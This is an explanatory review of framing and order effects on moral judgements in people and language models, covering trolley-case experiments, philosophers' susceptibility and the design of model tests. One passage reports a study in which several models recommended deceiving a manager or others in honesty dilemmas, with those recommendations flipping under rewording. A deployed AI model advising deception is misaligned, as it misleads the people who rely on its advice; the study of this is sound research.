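# Order, Wording and Demographic Effects in Human and Language-Model Moral Judgements

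## The restrictionist argument and its extension to language models

A person's moral judgement about a case can change with morally irrelevant features, such as the order in which cases appear or the words that describe an act. Psychologists and philosophers have measured such effects in people since the 1990s, and researchers have more recently put the same kinds of question to language models, the programs behind chatbots. The human findings started a dispute about whether philosophers may treat judgements about cases as evidence. The model findings bear on how far anyone should trust a chatbot's moral advice and whether a model can stand in for human survey respondents.

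### Intuitions and the cases that test them

A moral intuition is a judgement about a moral case that a person makes without deriving it from other beliefs. The lecture notes *Framing Effects* allow that someone may reach an intuition only after careful thought, so long as she accepts it independently of any inference. Some psychologists define the term more narrowly, as a strong, stable and immediate moral belief, but this definition requires the stability that the experiments are meant to test.

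Philosophers have long used invented cases to elicit intuitions. The best known involve a runaway trolley that will kill five people on the track. In the switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. People approve of diverting the trolley more often than of pushing the man, although both actions kill one person to save five. Judith Jarvis Thomson built an argument on a similar contrast in 1976. She compared a trolley driver who can steer towards one person with a surgeon who can kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five. She took it as a premise that the two differ morally, and used that premise to test theories rather than inferring it from one.

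Experimental philosophers turn such a case into a vignette, a short text that respondents read and then judge. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Experimental Philosophy*, Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) describe vignette studies as the experimenter's counterpart to philosophers' habit of consulting their own reactions. When researchers randomly assign each person to one of two versions of a vignette, they can attribute a difference in the answers to the difference between the versions.

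### Where restrictionism came from

Alexander and Weinberg (2007), in *Analytic epistemology and experimental philosophy*, distinguished two views of what such studies could do for philosophy. On the "proper foundation" view, surveys support appeals to intuition better than a philosopher's own reactions can. On the restrictionist view, experimental evidence that intuitions are unstable should limit their use as evidence. A year later, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg reported an order effect in support of the second view. Their case, from the theory of knowledge, concerned a man who always estimates the temperature correctly because of a change in his brain that he knows nothing about. Readers were less willing to say that he knows the temperature after seeing a clear case of knowledge, and more willing after seeing a clear case of ignorance. Later replications with much larger samples did not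 consistently reproduce the effect, which weakens one of the movement's founding examples. Order effects with trolley cases have replicated more consistently.

The restrictionist challenge needs more than an unstable answer. Weinberg and Crowley (2009), in *Loose Constitutivity and Armchair Philosophy*, break it into three claims:

- Experiments show that people's intuitions respond to a factor such as ethnicity or order of presentation.
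- The people in the experiments, mostly students and passers-by, resemble philosophers closely enough to license a conclusion about philosophers.
- The sensitivity leads away from the truth. (Some sensitivities do no harm: a judgement about whether someone knows a thing ought to respond to the quality of her evidence.)

Critics of the first claim question how widespread the instability is, and the extent of differences between demographic groups is still in dispute. Critics of the second argue that trained philosophers have better intuitions than the public. Sytsma and colleagues respond by pointing to a growing number of experiments in which irrelevant factors swayed philosophers too, although *Framing Effects* cites one study that found expert ethicists less susceptible than laypeople to some well-known biases.

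The third claim is the hardest to establish by experiment because nobody has an independent measure of philosophical truth. In *On the Limitations and Criticism of Experimental Philosophy*, Bach relays the suggestion that an order effect may be a form of learning. A reader who has just thought about pushing a man off a bridge may notice that diverting the trolley in the switch case also kills somebody, so her harsher verdict could be better informed. This defence is somewhat persuasive for scenario order, the sequence in which one respondent sees several vignettes. It is much less persuasive for a wording frame, one of two or more descriptions of the same facts, such as "save five" and "kill one", because the reader knows under either description that five people will live and one will die.

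As Sytsma and colleagues present the restrictionist challenge, it requires only that some intuitions are unstable and that nobody can reliably tell which ones before testing them. In Bach's formulation, the resulting demand is that people stop using intuitions as evidence in error-prone contexts until they can show that they have shielded those intuitions from distorting influences or that the influences did not affect them.

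### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

The moral philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave the challenge its most explicit form for ethics in 2008. A framing effect, in his broad usage, is any change in a moral intuition that comes from a morally irrelevant difference in presentation, whether of wording or of order. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his reasoning in five steps, which run in substance as follows:

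1. If moral intuitions arise in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, then they lack justification unless we can confirm them by inference.
2. Where framing effects act on moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects act on moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that they do.
5. So in those circumstances moral intuitions lack justification unless we can confirm them by inference.

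Confirming an intuition by inference means supporting it with another belief, such as a general principle. The argument challenges moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without such support. Its conclusion is that a person who knows about framing effects is not justified in relying on moral intuitions alone, even if those intuitions are true.

The second step requires a way to detect error without an agreed list of moral truths. Demaree-Cotton uses consistency. Someone who judges it wrong to divert the trolley when the question is worded as killing one person is committed to judging it wrong when the question is worded as saving five, because the wording does not change the act. If she would have judged it acceptable under the second wording, one of her two verdicts is mistaken, even if we do not know which.

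Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step for the sake of argument but objects to the second as it stands. If a change of wording altered one judgement in a hundred, that would be a framing effect, but it would hardly make the judgements unreliable. Perception also errs sometimes, and people are still justified in trusting it. So the second step should say that intuitions are unreliable where a frame is sufficiently likely to determine them, and the third should say that this likelihood is high in many circumstances. Sinnott-Armstrong sets no exact limit, but he gives examples where the risk of error is plainly too high: a process that errs at least half the time, or a belief to which it is reasonable to assign a 45% probability of error. The dispute is then about how likely frames are to determine intuitions, which experiments can estimate.

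In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) dispute the philosopher Joshua May's estimates that framing effects change only a minority of moral judgements, and those only slightly. They add that framing effects would be a problem even if his estimates were right. Demaree-Cotton's own list of objections includes one that supports them, which is that several frames may act on a judgement at once outside the laboratory. If three frames worked independently and each determined 20% of judgements, 49% of judgements would be determined by at least one of them. She knew of no study that had tested whether frames do work independently.

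Some intuitionists respond instead by giving up on verdicts about whole acts. Following W. D. Ross, they base ethics on intuitions about what counts for or against an act, such as that a death counts against it, and they expect these intuitions to survive any change of order or wording. Andow's (2017) *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* tested this idea. The results gave intuitionists some reassurance about framing but left it doubtful that such principles are self-evident. In the first experiment, about a quarter of the 199 participants did not agree that a bystander's death counted against the act that would cause it. In the second, 204 people judged both the switch case and a footbridge case, and 20% gave inconsistent answers about whether preventing five deaths counted in favour of acting.

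### How many judgements a frame determines

On Demaree-Cotton's definition, a frame determines a person's belief if changing only the frame would have led the person to form a belief inconsistent with the original one. The quantity at issue, the share determined by the frame, is the proportion of judgements for which this is true.

Her worked example comes from an experiment that the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron published in 1996. Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda with 40,000 miles on it. He knows that a manufacturing defect makes a third of that year's cars break down at about 50,000 miles. Kathy asks him which year had the defect, he lies and says 1983, and she buys the car. Every participant read three versions, in which Nick and Kathy were strangers, acquaintances or friends, and rated Nick's behaviour after each one on a scale from morally neutral to the most immoral thing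 a person could do. Half the participants began with the strangers and half with the friends. Of those who began with the strangers, 88% rated the lie as worse when Kathy was a friend, compared with 66% of those who began with the friends.

Demaree-Cotton concludes that there is a 22% chance that the order determined a given participant's judgement. That follows only if nobody switches against the overall trend. She states this assumption openly, expecting that people who answered against the influence of their frame would have given the same answer in the other frame. The data cannot confirm this, because each participant saw only one order and there is no record of what they would have said in the other. Some people may have switched against the trend, and each of them would cancel out someone who switched with it in the group totals. For example, a participant who began with the strangers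 might have condemned Nick severely and then given the same rating for the friend, though she would have rated the two cases differently had she begun with the friend.

The totals do limit the share of participants whose answer depends on the order. Here, "yes" means rating the lie to a friend as worse. Some people would say yes only with the strangers first, and others only with the friends first. The 22% difference between the experimental groups is the first share minus the second. The share whose answer depends on the order is the sum of the two, so it equals 22% plus twice the second share. The second share can be anywhere from zero to 12%, because these people would all say no with the strangers first, and only 12% of the participants given that order did. The total share therefore lies between 22% and 46%.

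| | Yes in both orders | Yes only with strangers first | Yes only with friends first | No in both orders | Share determined by the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest switches | 66% | 22% | 0% | 12% | 22% |
| Most switches | 54% | 34% | 12% | 0% | 46% |

Both rows reproduce the published percentages exactly. In general, if proportions *p* and *q* give the same answer under two frames, the share lies between the difference of *p* and *q* and the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*. (These limits leave out sampling error, which widens them.)

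The upper limit of 46% measures how many verdicts depend on order, so it can't be compared directly with Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%, which concerns error. If a person's verdict would flip with the order, one of the two possible verdicts is correct. With half the participants in each order, the flips therefore guarantee errors in only half of the judgements that depend on order, or between 11% and 23% of all judgements. The total error rate is at least that high, since people who answer alike in both orders may be wrong both times. Sinnott-Armstrong has therefore not shown a large probability of error from this experiment alone, and Demaree-Cotton's wider survey, in which the gap between groups averages about 20 points, does not show one either. However, Demaree-Cotton has not shown that the share of judgements that would flip is as small as the gap.

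To narrow the limits, researchers have to question the same people under both frames. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that comparisons between separate groups cannot by themselves measure the extent of framing effects. They studied four types of framing effect, with each participant answering under both frames. However, human participants who recognise a vignette may repeat their earlier answer to stay consistent.

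### How a language model arrives at a verdict

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict a large body of text, then adjust it, partly using human ratings, so that its replies suit its users. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they reply.

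Because of the draw, a model can answer the same question differently on repeated requests. Suppose a model gives "permissible" a probability of 70% for some vignette and "impermissible" 30%. Two identical requests will then produce different answers 42% of the time. A researcher who asked once with each wording and got two different verdicts would have learnt almost nothing about the effect of wording. She has to repeat each version many times and compare the frequencies, or turn down the temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters the draw. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, though tiny differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic can still change an answer.

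Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because a new conversation normally starts with no memory of the last. A researcher can therefore show the same model both orders without the first answer affecting the second. If she records the model's most probable verdict each time, she can directly count the vignettes on which it changes, so the gap between 22% and 46% in the car-sale example has no counterpart. If she samples answers instead, she has two probabilities to compare, and there is usually no further fact about what a particular sampled answer would have been under the other wording.

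Any moral verdict that a model produces is a simulated moral judgement. The term does not presuppose that the model believes anything, and a framing test needs only the verdict. A researcher or user may ask for that verdict in three roles:

- The model gives its own verdict when the prompt asks, for instance, whether diverting the trolley is permissible.
- It gives advice when a user describes a situation and asks what to do or who is to blame.
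- It imitates a respondent when the prompt tells it to answer as someone else would, often through a persona prompt, an instruction to reply as a person of a given age, nationality or other description.

A model can answer differently in each role without contradicting itself, much as a person who thinks pushing the man is wrong can correctly say how many of her neighbours would disagree.

### Reliable verdicts and faithful imitation

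Sinnott-Armstrong's question about the reliability of people's moral verdicts also applies to a model's own verdicts and advice, which are unreliable if an irrelevant change in the prompt would reverse them. When a model is used to imitate people, the test is whether its answers match those of the people it stands for. The same result can therefore count against a model as a judge and in its favour as an imitation. If 88% of people draw a distinction in one order and 66% in the other, a faithful imitation has to reproduce the drop, even though a reliable judge would show none.

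Reliability matters because many users already take moral advice from models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (March 2026) cites research in which some users rated such advice at least as trustworthy as human advice. Its own tests of four models found their verdicts fairly robust to surface noise in a story but highly sensitive to the point of view from which it is told. The way the researchers asked for a verdict also affected whether a model blamed or exonerated the narrator. A user who sees one answer to one phrasing cannot tell whether another phrasing would have changed it. Demaree-Cotton notes that if framing sways 20% of human judgements, this could mean that everyone is swayed a fifth of the time or that a fifth of people are swayed every time, and that experiments had not distinguished the two. When framing sways a widely used model, however, it changes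 the advice given to everyone who phrases the question that way.

Steady answers to famous cases are weak evidence of reliability. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (May 2026) compares five frontier models with and without written-out reasoning. It reports that the models agreed completely on its easy scenarios when they answered without such reasoning. It also warns that trolley cases and similar textbook examples are almost certainly in the training data of all five. The models may have memorised the consensus answer, which would be little evidence of how they would judge a dilemma nobody has written up. Weinberg and Crowley require that the people tested resemble the people of interest, and the cases tested should likewise resemble the cases of interest.

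Some researchers want to replace human respondents with language models, which answer in seconds and at little cost. This requires the models to imitate human judgements, and *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (August 2025) shows how a good match can mislead. It reported that GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70b and Centaur, a model tuned on data from psychology experiments, mirrored human judgements across a set of 30 moral scenarios. Yet people consider it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral. All four models are well behind those of late 2026, so the finding is weak evidence of how current models would rate the campaigns. The methodological problem does not depend on a model's age, because a model can agree with people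 on scenarios close to its training text and still make a large error on a case that differs from them by a word.

A further limit applies when the population's views are changing. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) observes that a model impersonating a community mostly reflects past views, since its answers follow the spread of views in its training text. A researcher who wants to know what people think now about a new moral question still has to ask some of them.

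## The order in which trolley cases are shown

Most people who read the switch case on its own accept diverting the trolley, but people who have just read the footbridge case accept it less often. Judgements about pushing the man depend much less on which case comes first. This asymmetry appears in data going back to 1996, and philosophers who specialise in ethics show it too.

### Which verdicts move

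In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (2011), Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel noted this pattern in earlier experiments. In one, by Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), respondents rated their agreement with an action from −5 to +5. The switch case averaged 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it followed two medical cases in which saving five patients meant killing a healthy person, by scanning his brain in one case and taking his organs in the other. Ratings of the medical cases hardly differed between the two orders.

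Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, in *An Experimental Investigation of Emotions and Reasoning in the Trolley Problem* (2008), compared the switch and footbridge cases. When the switch case came first, 94% of respondents called diverting the trolley acceptable, compared with 78% when it came second. The share who thought diverting it was obligatory fell further, from 34% to 11%. The shares who called pushing the man acceptable in the two orders were 46% and 48%.

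The effect extends to cases that philosophers use to test theories. The doctrine of double effect holds that causing a death as a means to a good end is worse than causing it as a foreseen side effect, and it is the orthodox explanation of why pushing the man seems worse than diverting the trolley. Thomson challenged the doctrine with the loop case, in which the side track curves back towards the five people. Diverting the trolley then saves them only because it hits one person and stops, so his death is a means, yet many moral philosophers still find the diversion permissible. Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011), in *Putting the Trolley in Order*, showed people the loop case after one of two other cases. Among those who had first seen the switch case, 34% denied that diverting the trolley in the loop case was permissible, compared with 56% of those who had first seen a case in which a button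 moves a bystander into the trolley's path. Thomson's counterexample works only if the diversion is permissible, and whether most people thought it was depended on which case they had seen first. Liao and colleagues conclude that intuitions about the loop case lose their supposed standing as evidence.

The philosopher Michael Otsuka wondered in 2008 whether philosophers accepted diverting the trolley in looping cases because Thomson had introduced those cases alongside the ordinary trolley case. He repeated the suggestion in the comments on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012). Schwitzgebel replied that he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and saw no strong relationship between the order in which an author presents the cases and the view the author reaches.

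Wiegmann and colleagues expected a larger order effect if each case closely resembled the one before it. They placed three intermediate cases between the footbridge and switch cases, including one that replaced the push with a trapdoor. Fifty participants in Göttingen rated all five, half starting with the footbridge case and half with the switch case, on a scale from 1 (the agent should not act at all) to 6 (he absolutely should). The switch case averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, and the share who disagreed with diverting the train rose from 32% to 68%. Pushing the man averaged 2.16 in both orders.

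The asymmetry arose because people in this experiment were much more likely to keep an initial "no" than an initial "yes". Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, only three agreed with the action by the end of the sequence. Of the 17 who began by approving the diversion, 11 had switched to disagreeing by the time they reached the push.

The size of that effect is uncertain because only 25 people saw the cases in each order. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, repeated the comparison with 162 people and only the switch and footbridge cases. Approval of the diversion was again lower after the footbridge case, by 0.60 standard deviations, and approval of the push did not detectably change. The Göttingen figures imply a drop of about 0.95 standard deviations for the switch case. The effect may have been larger in Göttingen because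 that study included intermediate cases, as Wiegmann and colleagues would expect, or because of chance in a small sample.

### Philosophers as respondents

Most of these respondents had no training in philosophy. The expertise defence holds that results from laypeople do not support conclusions about trained philosophers. Until the early 2010s, experimenters had tested laypeople almost exclusively, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this defence on professional philosophers, academics from other fields and people outside universities. Besides the trolley pair, they used pairs that compared a harmful act with an omission, such as snatching a life vest from a drowning person and failing to offer him one. Other pairs concerned moral luck, such as one drunk driver hitting a tree and another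 hitting a girl. Respondents rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad.

A larger share of people gave both actions in the trolley pair the same rating when the footbridge case came first, because they then rated the switch case lower, closer to the footbridge case. The share rose from 53% with the switch case first to 68% with the footbridge case first among non-academics, from 55% to 71% among academics outside philosophy, and from 54% to 73% among philosophers. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a specialism or competence in ethics, it rose from 50% to 75%. The differences between the groups were well within what chance could produce.

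At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether using one person's death as a means of saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Of the philosophers who had seen the switch case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who had seen the footbridge case first. When the order of a moral-luck pair pushed in the same direction as the order of the trolley pair, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel thinks that order influenced some philosophers' verdicts and that they then chose a principle to fit those verdicts.

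This result is also some evidence against the suggestion that an order effect is a form of learning. All the philosophers had read all the cases by the time they answered the question about the doctrine, so if order effects depended only on what a reader has seen so far, the two groups should have given similar answers. However, the finding did not replicate.

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to replicate it as part of a larger experiment designed to make expertise as likely as possible to reduce bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each respondent judged the switch case and one other, in random order. The other was either a footbridge case, with a hiker in place of the heavy man, or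 a trapdoor case, in which a lever drops the victim onto the track.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the respondents to reflect by considering arguments against their first reaction and imagining other versions of the case or other ways of describing it. The question then appeared after a 15-second delay. The researchers hoped that philosophers who recognised the first case would guess what was coming and guard against it.

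The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), where 4 is neutral.

| Case | Judged first | Judged second | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Footbridge | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

Order affected judgements of both cases, but it affected the switch case more, moving judgements across the neutral point. People judged the push in the footbridge case slightly less harshly after seeing the switch case, and this difference was statistically significant. Several earlier experiments had found no change in the footbridge case, but this one had about 700 ratings of it, enough to detect an effect that a sample of 50 would probably miss.

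Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no evidence that any of their measures of expertise reduced the order effect. These measures included familiarity with trolley cases, which 77% of the philosophers reported, as well as expertise on the issue (20%) and a stable opinion about it before the experiment (40%). The reflection instructions roughly doubled the median time people spent on the first case, from 49 seconds to 98, and 39% of the people who received them rated the two cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. But order mattered about as much with the instructions as without them. A defender of philosophical method can fairly reply that a minute and a half on a web page is not the kind of reflection that goes into a paper, but that would not explain the order effect among philosophers who said they had settled their opinion beforehand.

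The experiment is good evidence that expertise does not remove the order effect, but it leaves open whether expertise shrinks it. The share of ethics specialists who rated the two cases equally was 26% when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, the share rose only from 42% to 52%. Weighting the two groups by size gives a rise of about 14 points for philosophers as a whole, and the totals for the full sample then imply a rise of about 27 points for non-philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report a trend towards smaller order effects among philosophers on this measure, but it was not statistically significant (p = .08). But in the 2012 figures philosophers shifted slightly more than everyone else, and in 2015 the ethics specialists shifted more than other philosophers.

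The effect on principles disappeared in the new sample. Of the philosophers who had seen the switch case first, 59% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62% of those who had seen it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the new questionnaire omitted the moral-luck cases and added other material. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original, too few to settle the matter. We can reasonably treat the effect on verdicts as established and the effect on principles as doubtful.

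The other material included a test of wording, in which each respondent read two problems modelled on one that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In one, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A will save 200, and Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some respondents read how many people would be saved under each program, and others read how many would die. For each respondent, the second problem, about a nuclear accident, used the opposite wording.

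On the first problem they saw, 32% of philosophers chose the risky program when the wording described people saved, and 79% when it described deaths. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects were no less affected by the wording. On the second problem, choices in every group were closer to an even split, possibly because respondents carried over some of their answer to the first.

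One defence of these respondents is that they read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "will die" as "at least that many will die". The two wordings would then describe different prospects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have had the same effect on the second problem and less effect on experts, who presumably knew that the numbers were meant to be exact. They concede that some other reading might still make the answers rational.

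### Why the footbridge case moves less

Lanteri and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to emotion, drawing on the psychologist Joshua Greene's brain-imaging work. On their account, the thought of pushing a man to his death provokes an immediate aversion, which lingers and affects the next judgement. The switch case prompts less emotional reasoning about how many people will die, and this does little to reduce the aversion when the footbridge case follows.

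Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission. Someone who condemns the push may justify it with a rule, such as "you must not kill an innocent person". That rule also forbids the diversion in the switch case, so she condemns that too. If she had started by permitting the diversion, she would have formed no rule to apply to the push. Wiegmann and colleagues add that both mechanisms may be at work, since a rule might need emotional support before people extend it to a new case.

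Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann developed a third explanation in 2014, based on the causal structure of the cases. In the footbridge case, a single chain runs from the push to the man's death to the rescue. In the switch case, two paths lead from the lever, one to the rescue and one to the death, and readers normally attend to the path that leads to the rescue. The footbridge case draws attention to the link between acting and killing, so readers who see it first notice the matching link in the switch case and pay more attention to the death. Reading the switch case first has no similar effect, because the footbridge case has no path to the rescue that avoids the death.

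Wiegmann and Waldmann tested whether emotion about pushing causes the order effect. They used a case in which someone saves five people by pushing them off the track, and the train goes on to kill a person further along. If emotion were the cause, this case and the footbridge case should affect judgements of each other. Neither case affected judgements of the other, as the causal account predicts.

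Mihailov and colleagues tried to remove the emotion by replacing the people with teacups. A toy train or truck is about to break five cups. In one case the agent can save them by diverting the vehicle towards a single cup, and in the other by throwing a cup at it. When 311 people judged whether the agent should act, order affected their judgements of both cases. They found diverting less acceptable after seeing the throwing case (by 0.45 standard deviations), and throwing more acceptable after seeing the diverting case (by 0.27). It is hard to explain on the emotional account why order mattered at all here, and the causal account predicts an effect in only one direction. Mihailov and colleagues favour the causal account overall but call the two-way effect a puzzle.

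In the 2015 averages, order had the least effect on the footbridge case, which people condemn most. It had a larger effect on the trapdoor case and the largest on the switch case. Few people probably feel strongly about the teacups, and order affected both of those cases. This suggests that order affects a judgement less when people hold it more firmly, for whatever reason, though none of these experiments measured firmness separately.

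The asymmetry matters to restrictionists because their challenge assumes that nobody can reliably tell in advance which intuitions are unstable. Wiegmann and colleagues began with the simple rule that order affects judgements only of actions that people normally approve of, and only when those actions come straight after one that people condemn. They had to loosen this rule because judgements of the trapdoor case also shifted, although people tended to disapprove of it slightly when they saw it alone. The teacups and the small shift in the footbridge case do not fit the rule either. The rule still roughly predicts order effects in trolley cases, so a philosopher has more reason to distrust a verdict on the switch or loop case than one on the footbridge case.

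### Whether 80% stability is enough

Demaree-Cotton gathered the framing experiments on moral judgement that reported usable percentages, most of which tested order. She treated the difference between groups as the share of judgements determined by the frame, and found that an average of 80% stayed the same where an effect was significant. She argues that this puts the risk of error well below Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%, and low enough to give moral judgements at least an initial justification that further evidence could defeat.

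The average of 80% combines studies with different results. Half of her 30 significant effects come from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiment and have a mean of 87%, while the 15 from other studies have a mean of 73%. The lower figure probably exaggerates the instability, because a small study can reach significance only if it finds a large gap. Even so, readers should not assume that 80% holds for a typical experiment. It is also the highest value the data allow, because the gap between groups is only the minimum share of judgements determined by the frame. In the Göttingen experiment, where disagreement with the diversion went from 32% to 68%, that share could be anything from 36% to 100%.

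Four of the 30 effects left fewer than 70% of judgements unchanged, and Demaree-Cotton gives reasons to discount each of them. One comes from an experiment that changed the agent from a stranger called Jim to "you", which she thinks may be a morally relevant difference. The other three come from the Göttingen experiment. She objects to its small sample and to its question, which asked whether Karl should perform the action but did not mention morality, although the instructions at the start did. Mihailov and colleagues have since partly answered her objection to the sample size by replicating the asymmetry in a larger sample, although the effect was smaller.

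Demaree-Cotton also doubts that the results extend to moral intuitions in general. Experimenters choose strange and difficult dilemmas, and research outside ethics suggests that framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes. Reordering a questionnaire is unlikely to make people approve of torturing a child, for example. This is a good reason not to generalise from the trolley results to everyday morality. It is less reassuring about the dilemmas themselves, because philosophers who said they had stable opinions about them were as susceptible to order effects as the other philosophers.

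Andow (2016) replies differently in *Reliable but not home free?*, arguing that even if people mostly keep the same intuitions when the frame changes, the frame can alter how strong those intuitions are, and that this alone is a problem for moral philosophy. In Petrinovich and O'Neill's data, average agreement with diverting the trolley stayed on the positive side of the scale in both orders, but it fell by almost half. Someone who went from firm to hesitant approval would count as unchanged in Demaree-Cotton's percentages. Strength matters when a philosopher has to choose between a principle and a conflicting verdict about a case. Andow's point therefore limits what the 80% figure can establish, but it is hard to say by how much, since most of these experiments asked how good or bad an action was, or whether someone should do it, and did not ask how sure the respondent felt.

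Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments come close to testing Demaree-Cotton's suggestion that several frames may act on a judgement at once. In 2012, the order of the trolley pair alone produced a 16-point gap in philosophers' endorsement of double effect, and ordering two pairs to shift judgements in the same direction produced a 42-point gap. This fits her worry that framing effects accumulate, although the failed replication makes it weak evidence. In the 2015 wording problems, the second problem followed one with the opposite wording, and the gap between the two wordings shrank. Frames can apparently offset each other as well as add up. Multiplying the stability figures from separate experiments, as if frames worked independently, could therefore overestimate or underestimate the true error rate.

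The average effect of wording also depends heavily on which experiments are included. Demaree-Cotton left out problems like Tversky and Kahneman's because they ask people to choose a course of action rather than to evaluate one morally. Among philosophers in 2015, the gap between wordings on such a problem was 47 points, larger than any in her table. Her exclusion is defensible, but choosing between programmes to save lives is close to what many people would call a moral judgement. The 80% figure is good evidence against the claim that framing makes moral intuitions worthless, but it does not show that any particular verdict on a hard case can be trusted.

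### Scenario order in conversations with a model

A language model can show a scenario-order effect only when one conversation contains at least two cases. For example, its input for the switch case might include the footbridge case and its own verdict on it. Researchers often send each case in a separate conversation, so the footbridge case cannot influence the verdict on the switch case. Shuffling the cases then does not change the model's input for any case, so identical scores after a shuffle are not evidence that the model resists order effects.

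Reversing the answer options to a single question is a different test from reordering the cases, because a model may favour whichever option comes first, or the letter A, without any carry-over from another case. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, March 2026) tested Gemma-3 (three sizes), Qwen-3 (two sizes), Olmo-3 7B and Gemini 3 Flash on dilemmas in which honesty has a downside, such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's analysis when doing so would lose you a raise. The researchers varied the wording and punctuation of each dilemma, and whether the deceptive option came before the honest one. Recommendations to deceive often flipped to honesty under these changes, while recommendations to be honest rarely flipped.

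As in the human asymmetry, one verdict is much easier to change than the other, but the cause must be different because the models saw no earlier dilemma. Part of the imbalance could be chance. The models chose honesty about 80% of the time when they answered without reasoning first. If a model had an 80% chance of giving the honest answer to a dilemma on every attempt, a second attempt would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and only 20% of its honest ones, even with the same prompt. Yuan and colleagues found that many deceptive recommendations flipped when they simply sampled the model again.

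A test that matched the human experiments would need to present both cases in one conversation, one at a time, with a reply after each. A researcher would compare verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases when each comes first and when each comes second, and repeat both sequences often enough to separate the effect of order from sampling noise. Putting both cases in a single message would not be equivalent, because the model would have the second case in its input before it judged the first. Wiegmann and colleagues also showed their cases one at a time, so that participants could not withhold a judgement until the end or revise an earlier one.

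The researcher could also write the first verdict herself and let the model continue from there. If the model judged the diversion more harshly after a verdict condemning the push than after one permitting it, the earlier verdict would explain part of the order effect. If the verdict made no difference but the footbridge case still did, the case alone would be enough to produce the effect.

Comparisons between a model and people also have to match the conditions. A model's verdicts from separate calls correspond to human judgements of a case shown first or alone. In the 2015 experiment, the switch case had an average rating of 3.2 when shown first and 3.7 across both orders. A model that rated it 3.2 in a separate call would match the first-position average but would seem half a point too lenient compared with the pooled average.

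## Describing the same act as saving or as killing

Unlike an order effect, a wording effect can be tested with a single case. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, asked people to resolve dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half the participants read a Save wording and half a Kill wording, with identical outcomes. In the switch case, the Save wording describes diverting the trolley as saving the five people on the main track, and the Kill wording describes it as causing the death of the one person on the side track. More people agreed with diverting the trolley under the Save wording.

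These two wordings describe different results of the same act. Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem is a cleaner test because both of its wordings describe the same result. In the original version, 72% of respondents preferred the certain program to the gamble when told it would save 200 of the 600 people at risk, and 22% did when told that 400 would die.

### The pooled effect

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same options either by their good outcomes, such as lives saved, or by their bad ones, such as lives lost. In experiments that gave the two wordings to separate groups, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). For a yes-or-no verdict, that is a gap of roughly 20 percentage points, such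 as 60% against 40%.

That is about the same as the average gap in Demaree-Cotton's smaller survey. McDonald and colleagues say their evidence makes moral intuitions look less reliable than she suggests, but the pooled effect alone doesn't show this. Their stronger objection is that she treats a gap between groups as a share of judgements.

The size of the effect also varies a lot. About 80% of the spread in the results reflects real differences between experiments, and the rest is sampling error. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the reported variance implies that 95% of them lie between about −0.1 and 1.1 standard deviations. Wording may therefore have no effect in some moral cases and twice the average effect in others.

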